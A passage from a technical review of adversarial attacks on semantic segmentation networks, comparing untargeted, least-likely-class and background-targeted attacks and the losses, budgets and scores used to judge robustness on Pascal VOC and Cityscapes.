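In its own comparison on VOC, EroSeg was stronger than PGD, SegPGD, CosPGD and RP-PGD (a 2025 attack that concentrates on object regions and their boundaries) at every step count from 3 to 50. It reduced mIoU to below 3% by the tenth step. But Agnihotri and colleagues report that ten steps of CosPGD reduced mIoU to 0.69% on DeepLabV3 and 0.41% on PSPNet, with the same dataset, budget and type of network. Either the trained networks or the implementations of CosPGD must differ considerably. EroSeg's comparison also leaves out masked cross-entropy, the Jensen-Shannon loss and TsallisPGD, so its rank among the strongest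 attacks is unknown.

### Older claims of robustness

The scores that plain untargeted I-FGSM leaves are too high, and running it for longer does not always help. Agnihotri and colleagues attacked an ordinarily trained DeepLabV3 on VOC with a budget of about 8 levels and measured these mIoU scores:

| Attack | 5 steps | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8.00 | 7.02 | 7.01 |
| SegPGD | 4.86 | 3.84 | 2.15 |
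| CosPGD | 1.84 | 0.69 | 0.005 |

PGD made almost no progress after the tenth step. APGD with the same cross-entropy loss still left 5.14 after 100 steps, so choosing a better step size does not solve the problem either.

For an undefended network this changes little, since a network with an mIoU of 7 is already useless. Arnab and colleagues' finding that ordinary networks are vulnerable therefore stands, but the mIoU their networks kept is only an upper limit. Small differences between those networks are less reliable, because the order can depend on the attack. PSPNet scored higher than DeepLabV3 after three steps of SegPGD (9.19 against 6.76) but lower after five. Agnihotri and colleagues write that CosPGD gives the final order even after three steps, but their table shows PSPNet ahead at that point (7.03 against 4.44), and the order under CosPGD changes only between five and ten steps.

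Claims about defences depend more on the choice of attack loss. In Matyasko and colleagues' comparison at ε = 1, the VOC version of DDC-AT had an accuracy of 22.7% under attack with plain cross-entropy and 2.4% with masked cross-entropy. On Cityscapes, the figures were 16.2% and 2.7%.

Agnihotri and colleagues found another flaw in the original claims for DDC-AT. The released attack code scaled the images as if their values ran from 0 to 1, when they ran from 0 to 255. With the error corrected, mIoU on VOC was 26.9 after ten steps of I-FGSM and 23.0 after ten steps of CosPGD. The choice of loss made only a modest difference at so few steps.

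Plain untargeted I-FGSM is also a poor baseline for judging target classes. If a targeted attack does about as much damage, the reason may be that much of the untargeted attack's gradient came from pixels it had already flipped. A fair comparison needs an untargeted attack that uses one of the weighted losses.

### What benchmarks run

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* tests 76 trained segmentation networks with PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD, and measures each network's reliability by its lowest mIoU under these attacks. Including the two weighted attacks, SegPGD and CosPGD, keeps the worst failures of plain cross-entropy from distorting the scores. However, almost every network fails completely at ε = 8, so these scores do little to distinguish better networks from worse ones.

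All three attacks are untargeted, so the benchmark's results cannot show whether a network that resists random mislabelling also resists an attacker who wants one particular class. The benchmark's conclusion lists lens distortions, three-dimensional image corruptions and support for adversarial training as planned extensions, but not targeted attacks on segmentation.

### Targeted versions

CosPGD has a targeted form, which reverses both the direction of the step and the weight:

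w = 1 − p(t) / √(Σₖ pₖ²)

where t is the target class. Pixels far from the target now have weights near 1, and pixels that have reached it have weights near 0. Agnihotri and colleagues tested this form on optical flow, with the aim of making a network called RAFT predict no motion anywhere. On the KITTI 2015 driving dataset, the average distance from the target after 40 steps was 4.8 with CosPGD and 7.3 with PGD. After three steps the two attacks were practically equal, at 20.6 and 20.7. They report no targeted results for segmentation.

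The gain may be smaller for targeted attacks, because targeted cross-entropy already reduces the influence of pixels that have reached the target class. At a target probability of 0.75, a pixel has about a quarter of the maximum influence. If one other class has the remaining 0.25, the CosPGD weight would reduce this to little more than a hundredth of the maximum. That would help the attack concentrate on pixels that haven't reached the target class, but it might also let some that have reached it change back.

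Croce and colleagues show a few targeted examples on ADE20K at ε = 2, where the attack tries to make the network label the whole image "grass" or "sky". It completely changes the label map of an ordinary network but hardly changes that of their robust network. They give no success rates and leave a targeted version of their ensemble to future work.

These examples use the Jensen-Shannon loss, which is a doubtful choice for a targeted attack. Its weight on a pixel goes to zero with the probability of the label in the loss. In a targeted attack that label is the target, so the pixels furthest from the target get the least weight. A pixel where "sky" has a probability of 0.0001 gets a weight of about 0.0005, compared with 0.27 where the probability is 0.5. The robust network's apparent resistance may therefore be partly due to the loss. The Tsallis weight has the same defect in a targeted attack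 unless q is at least 1.

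## The least likely class as the target

Targeted I-FGSM attacks usually aim for the least likely class, the one to which the network gives the lowest probability. Kurakin and colleagues introduced this choice for image classifiers, in the same paper as the basic iterative method. ImageNet has a thousand classes, many of them similar, so an untargeted attack can succeed by making the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another, a mistake they considered uninteresting. The least likely class is usually very different from the true one, so an attack toward it might make the network mistake a dog for an airplane. Kurakin and colleagues saw less need for a target on small datasets such as handwritten digits, where the classes are all distinct.

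The argument for targeting the least likely class is that it makes the error more serious, which doesn't imply that the attack is stronger. It is also a weaker argument for segmentation, because most confusions between the classes of Pascal VOC (21) or Cityscapes (19) are already gross errors, although a few classes are similar, such as bus and truck.

### A separate target at every pixel

A classifier has one least likely class per image, but a segmentation network has one at every pixel. The target map is

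tᵢ = the class k with the lowest pᵢ(k)

Neighbouring pixels can have different targets, and the target map need not resemble a possible scene. For example, the attack might try to change one patch of sky to "bicycle" and the next to "train". Maag and colleagues describe the resulting predictions as unrealistic and completely broken, and say this is why other researchers developed attacks with more plausible targets.

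The ranking of the least likely classes can also be nearly arbitrary. If two classes have probabilities of 0.0000001 and 0.0000002, the difference determines the target but is little indication of which class would be harder to reach. When the network is extremely confident, several probabilities may round to zero, leaving those classes tied for least likely. Choosing the class with the lowest logit avoids such ties.

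### Fixed or recomputed targets

Kurakin and colleagues compute the least likely class once, from the unaltered image, and keep it for the whole attack. Arnab and colleagues write that their attack sets the target to the least likely class "in each iteration", which could mean that they use the same target at every step or choose a new one each time. Their formula does not show which they mean, because its symbol for the target has no step number.

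The two versions can behave differently. Suppose "train" has a logit of −6.0 at some pixel and "sky" has −5.9, and the first step raises "train" to −5.5. An attack with a fixed target continues to raise "train", while one that recomputes the target switches to "sky" and may later switch to a third class. The recomputed version still lowers the class that the network predicts, so it can cause errors, but it doesn't consistently raise any one class. It also has no fixed target map for measuring a targeted success rate.

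### The comparison by Arnab and colleagues

Arnab and colleagues ran untargeted and least-likely-class I-FGSM on nine VOC networks and six Cityscapes networks, with the same eight budgets and number of steps. They scored both attacks by mIoU against the correct labels, which measures how much damage each attack did but not how many pixels were assigned their target class.

The table gives the mean score over the networks at each budget, and the number of networks on which the least-likely-class attack was stronger.

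| ε | VOC, untargeted | VOC, least likely | Least likely stronger | Cityscapes, untargeted | Cityscapes, least likely | Least likely stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 56.3 | 61.1 | 0 of 9 | 47.6 | 51.4 | 1 of 6 |
| 0.5 | 47.6 | 53.0 | 0 of 9 | 40.8 | 43.6 | 2 of 6 |
| 1 | 42.3 | 50.0 | 0 of 9 | 31.1 | 33.3 | 1 of 6 |
| 2 | 28.0 | 32.2 | 2 of 9 | 19.6 | 23.0 | 0 of 6 |
| 4 | 17.7 | 17.3 | 5 of 9 | 11.7 | 13.9 | 2 of 6 |
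| 8 | 11.1 | 9.9 | 6 of 9 | 6.4 | 8.1 | 3 of 6 |
| 16 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 3 of 9 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 1 of 6 |
| 32 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 3 of 9 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 0 of 6 |

In Arnab and colleagues' results, the least-likely-class attack did more damage than the untargeted attack in only 29 of the 120 comparisons, although they call it the most powerful attack in their experiments. That description fits the multi-scale version of DeepLab v2, the network they were discussing at that point, at budgets of 8 and above.

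The individual networks differ a great deal. VGG and ResNet in this table are the image classifiers from which the encoders come.

| Network | ε = 1, untargeted | ε = 1, least likely | ε = 8, untargeted | ε = 8, least likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **VOC** | | | | |
| SegNet (VGG) | 21.3 | 22.0 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| DeepLab v2 (VGG) | 40.3 | 49.0 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| Dilated Frontend (VGG) | 42.1 | 49.1 | 9.1 | 5.4 |
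| FCN-8s (VGG) | 39.9 | 52.5 | 10.0 | 10.4 |
| FCN-8s (ResNet) | 42.0 | 47.8 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| Dilated Context (VGG) | 41.2 | 48.9 | 11.9 | 5.6 |
| DeepLab v2 (ResNet) | 47.3 | 56.9 | 13.1 | 11.3 |
| DeepLab v2, multi-scale (ResNet) | 55.8 | 65.2 | 20.9 | 15.5 |
| PSPNet (ResNet) | 51.1 | 58.5 | 7.8 | 11.1 |
| **Cityscapes** | | | | |
| E-Net | 22.6 | 19.2 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| ICNet | 30.9 | 33.8 | 7.6 | 8.9 |
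| FCN-8s (VGG) | 31.1 | 36.5 | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| Dilated Frontend (VGG) | 30.6 | 31.8 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Dilated Context (VGG) | 31.4 | 32.2 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| PSPNet (ResNet) | 40.2 | 46.1 | 8.9 | 16.9 |

At ε = 8, the least-likely-class attack is stronger than the untargeted attack on three of the six Cityscapes networks, by 0.1 to 0.6 points. The untargeted attack is stronger on the other three, by 1.3 to 8.0 points. PSPNet resists the least-likely-class attack better than the untargeted one at every value of ε on both datasets.

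### Why the order changes with the budget

Arnab and colleagues do not discuss this change of order, so the explanations here are inferences from their figures and the formula for the logit gradient.

With a small budget, an attack does the most damage by moving each pixel across the nearest boundary between two labels. The pixel in the earlier example has probabilities of 0.9, 0.0999 and 0.0001, and the first class is correct. The untargeted attack pushes the three logits in the proportions (−0.1, +0.0999, +0.0001), which lowers the first and raises the second about equally. An attack toward the third class pushes them in the proportions (−0.9, −0.0999, +0.9999), so it lowers both leading logits and much of the change goes into raising the third, which is far behind. For the same overall change in the logits, the untargeted attack closes the gap between the first two classes about 2.4 times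 as fast.

An attack toward the second most likely class would push in the proportions (−0.9, +0.9001, −0.0001), almost the same direction as the untargeted attack. The two attacks differ mainly in how much weight they give this pixel relative to others.

The results at ε = 0.25 and 0.5, where both attacks take a single step, fit this explanation. The untargeted attack is stronger there on all nine VOC networks, by about five points on average. At ε = 1 its average lead is 7.7 points, but this overstates the difference between the two goals, because the attacks take two steps at this budget and the second can undo the first. The single-step forms of the attacks differ by only 2.4 points on average at ε = 1, and the least-likely-class form is stronger on SegNet and Dilated Context.

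On VOC at ε = 1, taking two steps instead of one weakened the least-likely-class attack more than the untargeted one, raising average mIoU by 9.2 points compared with 3.9. FCN-8s (VGG) scored 52.5 under the least-likely-class attack at both ε = 0.5 and ε = 1, so doubling the budget did not strengthen the attack. Recomputing the target could explain why the second step weakened the attack, because a change of target after the first step could reverse the gradient's sign at many colour values, but a fixed target could produce reversals too. On Cityscapes, however, the second step strengthened the least-likely-class attack on four of the six networks.

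At medium budgets, distance to the target matters less, and the untargeted attack is weakened because the pixels it has already flipped dominate its gradient. The least-likely-class attack keeps a strong gradient at every pixel that has not reached its target. This could explain its lead on most VOC networks at ε = 4 and 8, but not why PSPNet is an exception or why Cityscapes shows no such lead.

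By ε = 32, most of the networks perform so poorly that the choice of attack makes little difference. The mIoU after the two attacks differs by less than 2.5 points on seven of the nine VOC networks. The largest exception is the multi-scale DeepLab v2, which has an mIoU of 14.0 after the untargeted attack and 7.1 after the targeted one.

The multi-scale network processes the image at 50%, 75% and 100% of its size and takes the most confident prediction at each pixel. Arnab and colleagues also computed perturbations on the whole network at ε = 8 and tested them on each scale separately. The three scales kept 39%, 34% and 22% of their clean mIoU after the untargeted attack, and 20%, 20% and 17% after the least-likely-class attack. The untargeted perturbation left the smaller scales comparatively intact. The gap between the two attacks was even wider when the network averaged the three predictions,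 keeping 38% of its mIoU after the untargeted attack and 17% after the least-likely-class attack, so taking the most confident prediction is not the cause.

### Counting wrong pixels instead

The least-likely-class attack was the stronger one at every budget tested on a newer network, DeepLabv3+. Maag and Fischer (2023), in *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation*, attacked this network on VOC with a step size of 1, using 5, 10 and 20 steps for the three budgets. They report the percentage of wrong pixels, which was 2.92 on clean images.

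| ε | One step, untargeted | One step, least likely | I-FGSM, untargeted | I-FGSM, least likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.81 | 19.68 | 56.73 | 64.30 |
| 8 | 17.93 | 19.66 | 74.94 | 82.51 |
| 16 | 16.67 | 17.65 | 80.98 | 91.68 |

The iterated least-likely-class attack leads by 7.6 points at ε = 4 and 8, and by 10.7 points at ε = 16. The single-step versions differ by at most two points. Any wrong label counts as a success, so the 91.68% includes pixels that changed to a class other than the target. The share that reached the target may be much lower.

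At ε = 16, these results are the opposite of those of Arnab and colleagues, whose untargeted attack was the stronger one on six of nine VOC networks. The networks and the scores both differ, and pixel accuracy and mIoU can rank the same two attacks differently. Suppose an untargeted attack leaves 19% of the pixels correct, all of them background. Background makes up 74% of VOC pixels, so its IoU is at most 0.26, and with every other class at zero the mIoU is at most 1.2 on the 0 to 100 scale. An attack that leaves only 8% of the pixels in each of the 21 classes correct makes more pixels wrong, but its mIoU can be as high as 8.

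Something similar may happen in practice. Maag and Fischer observe that the label maps contain only a few classes after untargeted I-FGSM, but many classes and segments after the least-likely-class attack. A class that disappears from the predictions has an IoU of zero, while one scattered over the image may overlap its true region by chance. Reporting both scores for the same altered images would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of score.

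Maag and Fischer also found that targeted attacks caused more misclassified pixels than their untargeted counterparts in tests of DeepLabv3+ and HRNet on Cityscapes. HRNet was more vulnerable in most cases.

In their 2024 study, Maag and colleagues extended the Cityscapes test to five networks. PIDNet, DDRNet and DeepLabv3+ are convolutional networks, while SETR and SegFormer are transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. Their clean mIoU ranged from 77.00 for SETR to 82.25 for SegFormer. For both targeted and untargeted attacks, the share of wrong pixels rose with the budget, and I-FGSM was stronger than single-step FGSM. The transformers were often more robust than the convolutional networks, and SegFormer tended to be more robust than SETR. No convolutional network was consistently the most robust. In discussing these results, Maag and colleagues compare networks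 and budgets but do not say whether targeted or untargeted attacks were stronger.

In *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness*, Hamscher, Heinert and colleagues (2025) trained segmentation networks on images repainted in the styles of various artworks, so that the networks would rely less on texture. The training improved relative accuracy under both kinds of attack, by up to 58.07% for an untargeted attack and up to 60.64% for a targeted one. These figures measure the benefit of the defence, so they offer little help in judging which attack is stronger.

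The untargeted attacks in these comparisons all use plain cross-entropy, so beating them is not evidence that the least-likely-class attack would also beat an untargeted attack with a weighted loss, such as SegPGD or CosPGD.

### What classifiers show about the target's rank

On ImageNet, the least likely class has a much clearer advantage. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues attacked an ordinary classifier that labelled 78.3% of clean images correctly. Its top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as correct if the true label is among the five most probable, was 94.1%. The two iterated attacks left these accuracies:

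| ε | Top-1, untargeted | Top-1, least likely | Top-5, untargeted | Top-5, least likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.4% | 23.3% | 43.1% | 49.3% |
| 4 | 28.1% | 5.5% | 34.8% | 18.8% |
| 8 | 26.4% | 1.8% | 30.2% | 7.8% |
| 16 | 25.9% | 0.7% | 28.8% | 4.4% |

The untargeted attack made little progress beyond ε = 4. Flipped pixels cannot explain this, since a classifier gives only one label per image, so targeting the least likely class must have some other advantage, at least on this network. Possibly, when a prediction is very confident, the gradient is so small that it can round to zero in an untargeted attack, but not in an attack toward an unlikely class. The same advantage may contribute to the segmentation results.

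These classification results compare a targeted attack with an untargeted one, so they do not show whether lower-ranked targets are harder to reach. Testing that requires attacks toward different targets, scored by how often the network predicts the target. *Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test for perturbations that transfer from one network to others. The attacks used 1,000 ImageNet-style images, a perturbation budget of 16 and 200 steps, with either random or least likely targets. The table gives the average percentage of images that the other networks classified as the target. The logit loss raises the target's logit directly instead of using cross-entropy.

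| Source network | Cross-entropy, random | Cross-entropy, least likely | Logit loss, random | Logit loss, least likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 21.1 | 11.3 | 38.6 | 25.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 8.7 | 3.0 | 24.2 | 12.3 |
| VGG-16 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 3.9 |
| Inception-v3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 3.0 |

Random targets were easier to reach than the least likely class from three of the four source networks, often with about twice the success rate. The least likely class was easier to reach from Inception-v3, but all of that network's success rates were very low. The target's rank may matter less in a white-box attack, where the attacker can use the attacked network's own gradients throughout.

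Similarity between the original class and the target probably explains part of the difference. *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (2021) notes that it is easier to make a classifier mistake a cat for a dog than for an airplane, and that choosing targets at random therefore makes transfer results fluctuate. A class chosen at random from a thousand will seldom be very similar to the original, but it will usually be more similar than the least likely class.

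*Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) provides related evidence from backdoor attacks on segmentation, in which an attacker tampers with the training data and later activates the backdoor with a trigger in the image. The attacks were more successful when the original class and the target were similar, and among the targets tested, "road" gave the highest success rate. Dissimilar targets still worked, including turning "car" into "sky". The size of the effect may not carry over to I-FGSM, because backdoors change what the network learns and I-FGSM leaves the network unchanged.

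Random and least likely targets work about equally well for adversarial training. Kurakin and colleagues trained one classifier on single-step examples with random targets and another on single-step examples with least likely targets, then attacked both with FGSM. The classifiers' accuracies differed by at most 0.3 points at any budget from 2 to 16. This comparison does not measure how hard the targets are to reach.

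Targeting the least likely class can also make a perturbation less effective against other networks, even when any error counts as success. At ε = 16, Kurakin and colleagues found that 30% to 46% of successful untargeted I-FGSM examples also fooled another ImageNet classifier, compared with 9% to 15% of the least-likely-class examples. Arnab and colleagues did not find the same gap in segmentation. When they tested perturbations from DeepLab v2 on FCN-8s (VGG) at ε = 8, FCN-8s kept 85% of its clean mIoU after the least-likely-class attack and 86% after the untargeted one.

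## The background as the target

On Pascal VOC, an attacker can target the background class at every pixel, so that every object disappears from the label map. Rony and colleagues propose this target because untargeted attacks can produce label maps so unrealistic that a filter could easily reject them.

Targeting the background is nearly the opposite of targeting the least likely class. The background is the most likely class at most pixels of a VOC image, so the prediction already matches most of the target map before the attack begins.

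### When a targeted attack has to be harder

For an image classifier, a targeted attack can never be easier than an untargeted one. The target differs from the correct label, so any perturbation that produces the target also produces an error. The smallest untargeted perturbation is therefore at most as large as the smallest targeted one:

ε*(untargeted) ≤ ε*(targeted)

The same argument works for segmentation if the target differs from the correct label at every scored pixel. The all-background target breaks this condition at pixels whose correct label is background. At those pixels, the targeted attack succeeds when the prediction stays background, which counts as a failure for the untargeted attack.

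Suppose a network labels an image perfectly and a share q of the pixels is background. To meet the 99% criterion, the untargeted attack must change 99% of the labels, while the attack toward background must change only 99% − q. At the VOC average of 74% background, that is 25% of the labels.

The criterion is also easier for the background attack to meet. It allows failure at 1% of all pixels, which is nearly 4% of the object pixels if objects cover 26% of the image. In the earlier image with 90 background pixels and 10 object pixels, it is 10% of the object pixels.

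Having fewer labels to change does not guarantee a smaller perturbation. The budget ε limits each colour value separately, so changing more pixels does not use it up. A single pixel whose label is hard to change could require the same ε as the whole image. Fewer label changes help mainly because the perturbations needed for different pixels conflict less, and because the hardest labels to change may be ones that can stay the same.

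On object pixels alone, the smallest untargeted perturbation can be no larger than the smallest one toward background, since turning an object pixel into background makes it wrong. If the untargeted perturbation is larger for the whole image, the extra size must come from the background pixels, which the untargeted attack has to turn into objects.

### The smallest perturbations on Pascal VOC

Rony and colleagues tested untargeted attacks and attacks toward background with the 20-step I-FGSM search described earlier, counting every failure as 255. On DeepLabV3+ with a ResNet-50 encoder, the median was 146.32 for the untargeted attack and 0.47 for the attack toward background, a ratio of about 311.

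A budget of 146 is far above the imperceptible range, since 128 is already enough to turn any photograph into a uniform grey rectangle. The untargeted attack can still do serious damage at small budgets. Maag and Fischer's untargeted I-FGSM made 81% of the pixels wrong on a similar network at ε = 16. Most of the damage comes early, and the search then uses a huge budget on the remaining pixels.

A better attack almost closes the gap. Rony and colleagues developed ALMA prox, which minimises the size of the perturbation directly instead of testing one budget after another. Slightly simplified, it minimises

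maxⱼ |δⱼ| + Σᵢ P(dᵢ, μᵢ)

where the first term is the largest change to any colour value. The number dᵢ is positive while pixel i has not met the attacker's goal and negative once it has, and the penalty P grows with dᵢ. Each pixel has its own multiplier μᵢ, which the attack adjusts as it runs to put more weight on unmet goals and less on those already met.

Each iteration takes a gradient step to reduce the penalties, then a "proximal" step that shrinks the perturbation by choosing a cap β and clipping every change to between −β and β. If three changes are 0.9, 0.4 and −0.2 and the cap is 0.5, they become 0.5, 0.4 and −0.2. A lower cap gives a smaller perturbation but undoes more of the gradient step, so β is chosen to best balance these two effects. The attack also gradually drops the most difficult 1% of pixels from the optimization, since the 99% criterion does not require them.

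On the same network, ALMA prox with 500 steps needed a median perturbation of 0.32 levels for the untargeted goal and 0.25 for the background. Perturbations below one level therefore exist for both goals, but I-FGSM failed to find the untargeted ones. Most of I-FGSM's apparent advantage when targeting the background comes from its weak untargeted attack, not from the network resisting untargeted errors.

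The other VOC networks follow the same pattern. The table gives the median smallest perturbation on the 0 to 255 scale.

| VOC network | I-FGSM, untargeted | I-FGSM, background | ALMA prox, untargeted | ALMA prox, background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+ (ResNet-50) | 146.32 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| DeepLabV3+ (ResNet-101) | 124.14 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| FCN (HRNetV2 W48) | 227.11 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
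| DeepLabV3 (DDC-AT) | not tested | not tested | 0.78 | 0.52 |

Under ALMA prox, the untargeted goal needs a perturbation about 1.3 to 1.6 times as large as the background goal does. Even this difference could partly come from the attack, since its results are upper bounds on the smallest perturbations.

On the adversarially trained DDC-AT, the mean perturbation under ALMA prox was 2.17 for the untargeted goal and 0.54 when the target was the background, so a minority of images were much harder to attack with the untargeted goal than the median image. These figures are weak evidence about networks with real robustness, since Croce and colleagues showed that DDC-AT has almost none.

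ALMA prox may also be a poor guide on more robust networks. Halmosi and colleagues clipped its perturbations to ε = 8 and tested them on a Cityscapes network trained only on adversarial examples. The clipped perturbations reduced per-image mIoU from 33.37 to 30.86, whereas an attack with the Jensen-Shannon loss reduced it to 17.15.

### A substitute for the background on Cityscapes

Cityscapes has no background class, so Rony and colleagues constructed a different target. They found the most common label at each image position across the whole training set. This map had too much fine detail to look like a real label map, so they drew a smoothed version with road, sidewalk, cars, buildings, vegetation, sky and an unlabelled region. They used this same target for every image.

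This target also partly matches the correct labels, because the road is usually near the bottom of the picture and the sky near the top. But it requires more than an all-background VOC map does, because the attack has to produce several classes with boundaries in prescribed places and may have to make the model predict cars on an empty road. Rony and colleagues do not report how many pixels match the target before the attack.

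| Cityscapes network | I-FGSM, untargeted | I-FGSM, majority map | ALMA prox, untargeted | ALMA prox, majority map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+ (ResNet-50) | 255 | 255 | 0.24 | 1.15 |
| FCN (HRNetV2 W48) | 255 | 115.76 | 0.40 | 1.11 |
| SegFormer (MiT-B0) | 106.34 | 5.91 | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| SegFormer (MiT-B3) | 255 | 51.73 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| DeepLabV3 (DDC-AT) | not tested | not tested | 0.81 | 3.64 |

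With ALMA prox, the usual rule for classifiers holds again, and the targeted attack requires a larger perturbation than the untargeted one on every network. The targeted perturbation is about twice as large on the larger SegFormer and close to five times as large on DeepLabV3+. On the adversarially trained network, reaching the target map takes a perturbation of 3.64, which is still small but more than three times what any of the ordinary networks requires.

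I-FGSM gives the opposite order on both SegFormers and on HRNetV2, where it reaches the target map with a smaller median perturbation than it needs to cause errors of any kind. On DeepLabV3+, it succeeds too rarely to give an order. The untargeted mean is 242.15, so the attack succeeded on at least a few images, but the targeted mean is exactly 255, so it failed on all of them.

The targeted attack on DeepLabV3+ failed but may have come close to succeeding. With the same 20 steps, MI-FGSM, which adds momentum by carrying part of the earlier gradients into each step, reached the target map at a median of 4.26. PGD reached it at 3.49 with 40 steps but failed on every image with ten steps, even with random restarts. Twenty steps without momentum are evidently too few to make 99% of the pixels match a detailed map.

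### Overlap, class frequency and the loss

Rony and colleagues call the small perturbations toward background "expected" because background is the most frequent class in VOC. Frequency can have two effects here. When a test image has many background pixels, more of the target is already in place (the overlap). A high share of background pixels in the training data may also bias the network toward predicting background when the evidence is unclear. The shape of the loss is a separate cause, unrelated to frequency.

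The effect of the loss is easiest to isolate because Rony and colleagues ran several attacks with the same goals on the same networks. The table gives medians for DeepLabV3+ with ResNet-50.

| Attack | VOC, untargeted | VOC, background | Cityscapes, untargeted | Cityscapes, majority map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM, 20 steps | 146.32 | 0.47 | 255 | 255 |
| PGD, cross-entropy, 40 steps | 80.10 | 0.37 | 255 | 3.49 |
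| PGD, logit difference, 40 steps | 7.22 | 0.62 | 17.75 | 8.37 |
| DAG, larger step size | 5.69 | 4.21 | 6.30 | 11.34 |
| ALMA prox | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 1.15 |

The two PGD attacks differ only in the loss. Replacing cross-entropy with a scaled difference between two logits reduces the untargeted median on VOC from 80.10 to 7.22, while the median toward background rises from 0.37 to 0.62. The overlap and the training data are the same in both rows, so they can't explain this change. The change is consistent with the gradient imbalance described earlier, which weakens untargeted attacks that use cross-entropy but not targeted ones.

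DAG, the attack by Xie and colleagues, excludes every pixel that has already met the goal. Its targeted and untargeted medians on VOC differ by a factor of only 1.35. On Cityscapes, the target map is harder to achieve than untargeted error with both DAG and ALMA prox. Targeted attacks thus have a large advantage when they use cross-entropy, but not when they concentrate on pixels that have yet to meet the goal.

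Overlap probably accounts for part of the remaining difference under ALMA prox. By the earlier argument, if the attack came close to the true minimum for both goals, the excess for the untargeted goal must come from having to turn background into objects. But a single-class target does not need overlap to work. In examples from Croce and colleagues, an attack at ε = 2 filled an ordinary network's label map with "grass" or "sky", even where that class was mostly absent from the image.

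The effect of class frequency in training is the hardest to establish. Halmosi and colleagues found that some adversarially trained VOC networks "essentially focus on predicting and protecting the background". In their results, PSPNet trained only on SegPGD examples labels 79.12% of all pixels correctly on clean images, but only 38.46% of object pixels. Background makes up 74% of the pixels, so the network's accuracy on background must be roughly 93%.

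Under attack, the same calculation gives 59% on background and 9% on objects. For the tiny network of Croce and colleagues, the figures fall from about 95% to 78% on background and from 86% to 53% on objects. The background figures are approximate because Halmosi and colleagues choose the strongest attack separately for each score. Still, in both networks the attack removes a larger share of the correct object labels than of the correct background labels.

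This is consistent with a strong learned bias toward background, but background also differs from objects in other ways. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* describes large, uniform background regions as relatively stable and pixels in small objects as easier to change. The predicted class of a large patch of wall might therefore be hard to change even if walls were rare in training.

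Class frequency does not fully explain how easy a target is to reach. The Cityscapes target consists of the most common class at each position, yet ALMA prox needs a larger budget to reach it than to cause arbitrary errors. A target made of common classes can still be hard to reach if the attack also has to reproduce a prescribed layout. Sorting VOC images by their share of background would help isolate the effect of overlap, and training networks with different weights on the background class would help isolate the effect of frequency.

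### Masks with only two classes

Many segmentation networks have only two classes, object and background. An object pixel can then only be misclassified as background, so on object pixels an untargeted attack has the same goal as one that targets the background.

The two losses still differ. Let p be the probability of "object" at an object pixel. By the formula for the logit gradient, the two attacks push the logits as follows:

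| Attack | Object logit | Background logit |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, away from object | −(1 − p) | +(1 − p) |
| Targeted, toward background | −p | +p |

Both attacks push the object logit down and the background logit up by equal amounts, so their gradients at a pixel have the same direction and differ only in weight. At a confident object pixel with p = 0.98, the targeted attack's weight is 49 times as large. With a single pixel, one FGSM step would be identical for both attacks, since taking the sign discards the weight. With many pixels, the gradients can conflict at a given colour value, and the weights then determine the sign of the step.

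Over the whole image, the goals differ again, because an untargeted attack must also turn background into object, and a perfect one swaps every label. *TrackPGD* (2024), an attack on video object trackers, lists this need to switch labels as one of two obstacles to using SegPGD on masks. The other is that there are far fewer object pixels than background pixels.

The terminology is inconsistent for the same reason. *Attack-SAM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes removing a mask as conceptually untargeted, because the result only has to differ from the original. *MBA* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of loss to produce an all-background mask and calls the attack targeted. Mask removal is best described as an attack toward background, because a successful attack doesn't change the predictions for background pixels.

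### Medical masks

Medical images often have a small object, such as a tumour, on a large background. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Impact of Adversarial Examples on Deep Learning Models for Biomedical Image Segmentation*, attacked networks that outline the optic disc in photographs of the eye and lesions in photographs of skin. Each target was the mask of a different image chosen at random, so the attack had to remove object pixels in some places and add them in others.

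The simplest version of the attack included every pixel in its objective at every step. The improved version left out pixels whose predictions already matched the target, and the final version also adjusted the step size. The table gives averages over 1,000 attacked images. IoU measures the overlap between the predicted object and the target object.

| Version | Optic disc, IoU | Optic disc, matching pixels | Skin lesion, IoU | Skin lesion, matching pixels |
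|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pixels | 47% | 94% | 43% | 88% |
| Unfinished pixels only | 94% | 99% | 89% | 98% |
| Unfinished pixels, adjusted step | 97% | 99% | 89% | 98% |

Leaving pixels that already match the target out of the objective about doubles the IoU, which is further evidence that the objective affects the result. The share of matching pixels barely changes, because most of the background matches whatever the attack does. Here, 94% of pixels match, but the object overlaps its target by less than half.

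These perturbations are large by the measure used for I-FGSM, the maximum change to any pixel. That maximum averaged 0.17 on the 0 to 1 scale for the optic disc and 0.16 for skin lesions, or about 43 and 41 on the 0 to 255 scale. Ozbulak and colleagues minimise the Euclidean distance between the images, which permits large changes at a few pixels. Rony and colleagues attribute the large perturbations to a penalty with a fixed weight. The results do not show whether removing object pixels was easier than adding them, because the scores combine the two.

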